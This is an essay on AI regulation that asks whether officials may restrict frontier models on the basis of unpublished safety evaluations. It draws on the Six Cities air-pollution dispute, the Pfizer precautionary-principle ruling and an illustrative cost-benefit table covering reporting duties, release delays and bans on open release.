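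The reanalysis achieved most of what publishing the data would have. Sceptics could read what the second team had tried and found, though they could not see the medical records. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's approach in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA*, agreeing that the agency did not have to obtain and publish the data behind every study it used.

The argument came back under the first Trump administration. On 6 January 2021 the EPA issued a rule telling its staff to give more weight to important studies if outsiders could get the underlying data and check them. Supporters said this would lead to better science. Critics feared it would push aside Six Cities and much other research on human health, because patients' records must stay private. A federal judge in Montana ruled that the rule could not take effect immediately, and on 1 February he struck it down at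 the request of the new administration.

Green politicians had sued to get the glyphosate studies published, and an environmental group led the lawsuit against the 2021 rule. These positions are more consistent than they look, because secrecy in the glyphosate dispute protected the company whose product was under review, while in Six Cities it protected 8,111 people with no stake in the particle limit. The Six Cities researchers had also let someone else check their data. An undisclosed AI finding can resemble either case, depending on whether the developer is protecting its business or the public and whether it has shown the evidence to anyone able to contradict it.

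Six Cities is still an easier case than a biological evaluation, because Krewski's team could publish every step of its method without helping anyone hurt people.

### What precaution demands

A regulator that waits for proof that a model has helped someone make a weapon will act too late. In European law, the precautionary principle allows officials to act before scientists have established how large a risk is. The European Commission set out how it would use the principle in a Communication of February 2000. Officials must first identify a possible danger and evaluate it scientifically, as completely as they can. If serious uncertainty remains, they may take measures that are proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks. They should also weigh the benefits and drawbacks and review the measures as new data arrive. They may require anyone who wants to sell the product to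 produce the missing evidence. The Commission also wanted the procedure to be transparent and to involve interested parties as early as possible.

The General Court tested the principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned this use, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proved this had happened, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk.

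Pfizer lost, and the court held that the Council did not need conclusive proof. But it held that a ban could not rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", and that nobody could demand zero risk. The data available at the time had to adequately support the fear. Officials had to obtain a scientific assessment based on the principles of excellence, independence and transparency. They could depart from their committee's conclusion only for reasons that met at least the same scientific standard.

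The most common warning in system cards, "We cannot rule it out", would probably not meet this standard by itself. No amount of testing can rule out every danger, so a regulator who acted on that warning alone would be demanding zero risk. The test scores behind the warning might meet the standard. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on practical laboratory problems, compared with those of experts, point to a particular danger, even if they don't show how large it is.

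Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the industry's warnings could be part of its marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is a fair challenge to companies, but it would be a mistake for regulators to adopt it as a rule. They would be relying on the company's description of the danger instead of an assessment, and companies would learn to stop issuing warnings.

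### The case that unseen evidence is enough

Suppose a regulator has read a convincing secret evaluation and wants to restrict models because of it. The argument that the regulator may do so has five steps.

1. The standard in *Pfizer* asks whether the data available at the time adequately support a fear.
2. Whether they do depends on the data, not on how many people have read them.
3. A regulator can have competent scientists outside the company assess confidential data.
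4. Publishing some of the data would help to cause the harm that the regulator wants to prevent.
5. A regulator can therefore meet the standard with evidence that only it and its scientists have seen, and a rule against this would leave it weakest against the most dangerous findings.

The Six Cities study supports the claim that scientists can assess secret data properly. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme, under which developers publish less as results become more alarming, lends some support to the conclusion that a regulator should be able to act on unpublished evidence. A regulator limited to published evidence would find it easiest to act on the least worrying models.

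The argument moves too quickly from what the data support to what the regulator has shown. A secret study may be sound, but a regulator that restricts other people's work must also convince a court, and eventually the public, that it is. Pfizer knew the studies on virginiamycin and disputed them at length, so the judges could see how well each one withstood Pfizer's criticism. If they had been given only the Council's account of the evidence, the judges would have been reviewing the Council's summary of its own reasons.

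The danger of publication also justifies withholding only some of the evidence. A regulator can keep the tasks and methods secret and still publish the number of participants, their scores, and the threshold for action it set in advance. If it publishes nothing, it is withholding more than the danger requires.

### The case that it is not

The opposing argument starts from the procedural side of the same judgment.

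1. The standard asks for an assessment that is transparent as well as expert, not just for data that would support the fear if somebody assessed them well.
2. Regulators and their scientists make mistakes, and the people a rule harms have the strongest reason to look for them and often the best knowledge.
3. Those people can't find mistakes in evidence they can't see.
4. Precaution already lets a regulator act without proof, so the chance to challenge its evidence is one of the few things that separate a supported fear from a guess.
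5. Evidence that the people bound by a rule can't contest therefore does not meet the standard.

The step about mistakes is well supported. Anthropic could correct the Defense Department's mistake about Claude once it saw the memo, and the false alarm over the botulinum toxin lasted until other laboratories could test the toxin.

One reply is that the people bound by a rule sometimes have the evidence. If the AI Office restricts a model because of its Model Report, for example, the developer can contest every line because it wrote the report. The objection to withheld evidence is strongest where a rule binds people who had no part in the tests, such as rival companies or the users of a freely available model. It also applies where officials rely on an outsider's report and keep the details from the company, as when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5.

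People with access to withheld evidence can also challenge it on behalf of those without access. Krewski's team had access that the critics of Six Cities lacked, and it found an error that they could not have found from the published paper. The value of such a check depends on who chooses the checkers. Both sides had some reason to trust an institute that the EPA and carmakers paid for jointly. A panel picked by the regulator alone, or paid for by the leading AI companies, would be a weaker substitute. Checking also takes time, and the EPA had to set its limits three years before the Krewski report came out.

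Neither argument succeeds as stated. A regulator can meet the standard with evidence it may not publish if independent scientists have reassessed that evidence and were free to disagree in public, and if the regulator publishes everything that isn't hazardous. Without these conditions, a restriction rests on the regulator's word, and the remaining question is how much a regulator should be able to do on its word alone.

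### Should costly measures need more open evidence?

One answer is that regulators should give unseen evidence less weight as a measure becomes more burdensome and more permanent. They could request information because of something they had only heard about, but would need evidence that others could examine before closing a business. The Commission's proportionality requirement is consistent with this approach, but it doesn't cover how secrecy should affect the weight of evidence.

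Simple arithmetic gives the idea some support. A measure is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real exceeds the measure's cost divided by the harm it would avert. The table uses invented figures to show how the calculation works.

| Measure | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report test results to the regulator | €10 million | €1 billion | 1% |
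| Three-month delay to a release | €500 million | €2 billion | 25% |
| Ban on releasing a class of models openly | €6 billion | €10 billion | 60% |

In the earlier worked example, a developer's warning raised an outsider's estimate of serious uplift from 20% to 33%, and a separate tester's finding raised it to 80%. With those numbers, the reporting duty is worthwhile before anyone has shown the regulator anything, the delay is worthwhile after the developer's warning, and the ban is worthwhile only after the separate tester's finding.

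#### A reporting duty

The idea works well for a reporting duty, which needs so little evidence that keeping it secret hardly matters. The Commission sent its November questions partly because of newspaper stories, and it would have been unreasonable to ask it to prove its suspicions first. A mistaken request takes up some of a company's staff time, and the answers may show that the worry was groundless. The duty also falls on whoever holds the evidence, so the people it binds can inspect that evidence themselves.

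A regulator that collects unredacted threat models and lists of weak points in safeguards becomes a target for hackers, and a leak could do more damage than the original finding. The state laws already require officials to limit who can read the confidential reports. A regulator with poor security should ask for less, or read the material on the developer's premises, as Illinois's auditors may have to do.

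#### A delayed release

Withheld evidence should be enough for a regulator to start a short delay, provided that the developer learns the substance of the concern and can answer it. The developer loses revenue and may lose its lead over rivals, and people who would use the model to find flaws or develop medicines have to wait. But the delay is temporary, and the regulator can use the time to have someone else repeat the test. The AI Act sets a similar threshold for one of the Commission's stronger powers, letting it require mitigations after its own evaluation of a model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk.

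The difficulty comes when officials renew the delay. Four three-month delays add up to a year's ban, though each seems minor on its own. The evidence required should therefore depend on the total time a model has been held back. For a first delay, it could be a confidential report with a published summary. For a second, the regulator should have an independent team's verdict, which it can get in about three months if the team already has access. If the regulator has not tried to get one, its claim that the risk is urgent becomes harder to believe.

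The developer of a delayed model can contest its own test results but not a secret report from a competitor, which may gain from the delay. A regulator that relies on such a report should show it to the developer under a confidentiality agreement. Safety is seldom a good reason to refuse, since the developer already has the model and knows better than anyone how to make it misbehave.

#### A ban on open release

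An open release lets anyone download a model's weights and run or retrain it without the developer's filters. A ban on such releases would be the most burdensome of the three measures and would bind the most people, so on the proposed scale it should need the most open evidence. But the scale accounts only for the permanence of the measure and ignores the permanence of the harm. A legislature can repeal a ban the next year, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

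If the harm from a mistaken release is permanent, it should count for more. If the ban would avert €40 billion of harm instead of €10 billion, the break-even chance falls from 60% to 15%, below the outsider's initial 20%. The ban would then be worthwhile without any evidence, secret or open, and anyone could justify any restriction the same way by naming a large enough harm. The rule against conjecture in *Pfizer* prevents this. The size and permanence of a possible harm can lower the probability that a regulator needs, but they can't replace a scientific assessment.

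An assessment that supported a ban on open release would also probably come from a company with a commercial interest in the ban. The companies with the most capable models, the most detailed secret tests and the closest links to regulators mostly sell access to closed models, which compete with open ones. The ban would bind university laboratories and small firms, among others, that have no part in those tests. The argument about contesting evidence is strongest in this case. A closed developer's private finding should count for very little towards such a ban until a team with no stake in the market has reassessed it.

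Regulators also have less need for secrecy here than with closed models. Anyone can download existing open models, measure their scores on public tests and see how easily retraining removes their refusals. A regulator could publish that evidence, along with the level of ability at which it would step in, and withhold only the threat model and the hazardous tasks. It could also restrict one model at a time and let each restriction expire on a set date unless officials renew it, which would be closer to the provisional measures described in the Communication.

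A ban also averts less harm if people can get a similar model elsewhere. If a developer beyond the regulator's reach has already released one, the ban in the invented example might avert only €3 billion of harm while still costing €6 billion. No secret finding about the model's abilities could then justify the ban. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether such a model exists.
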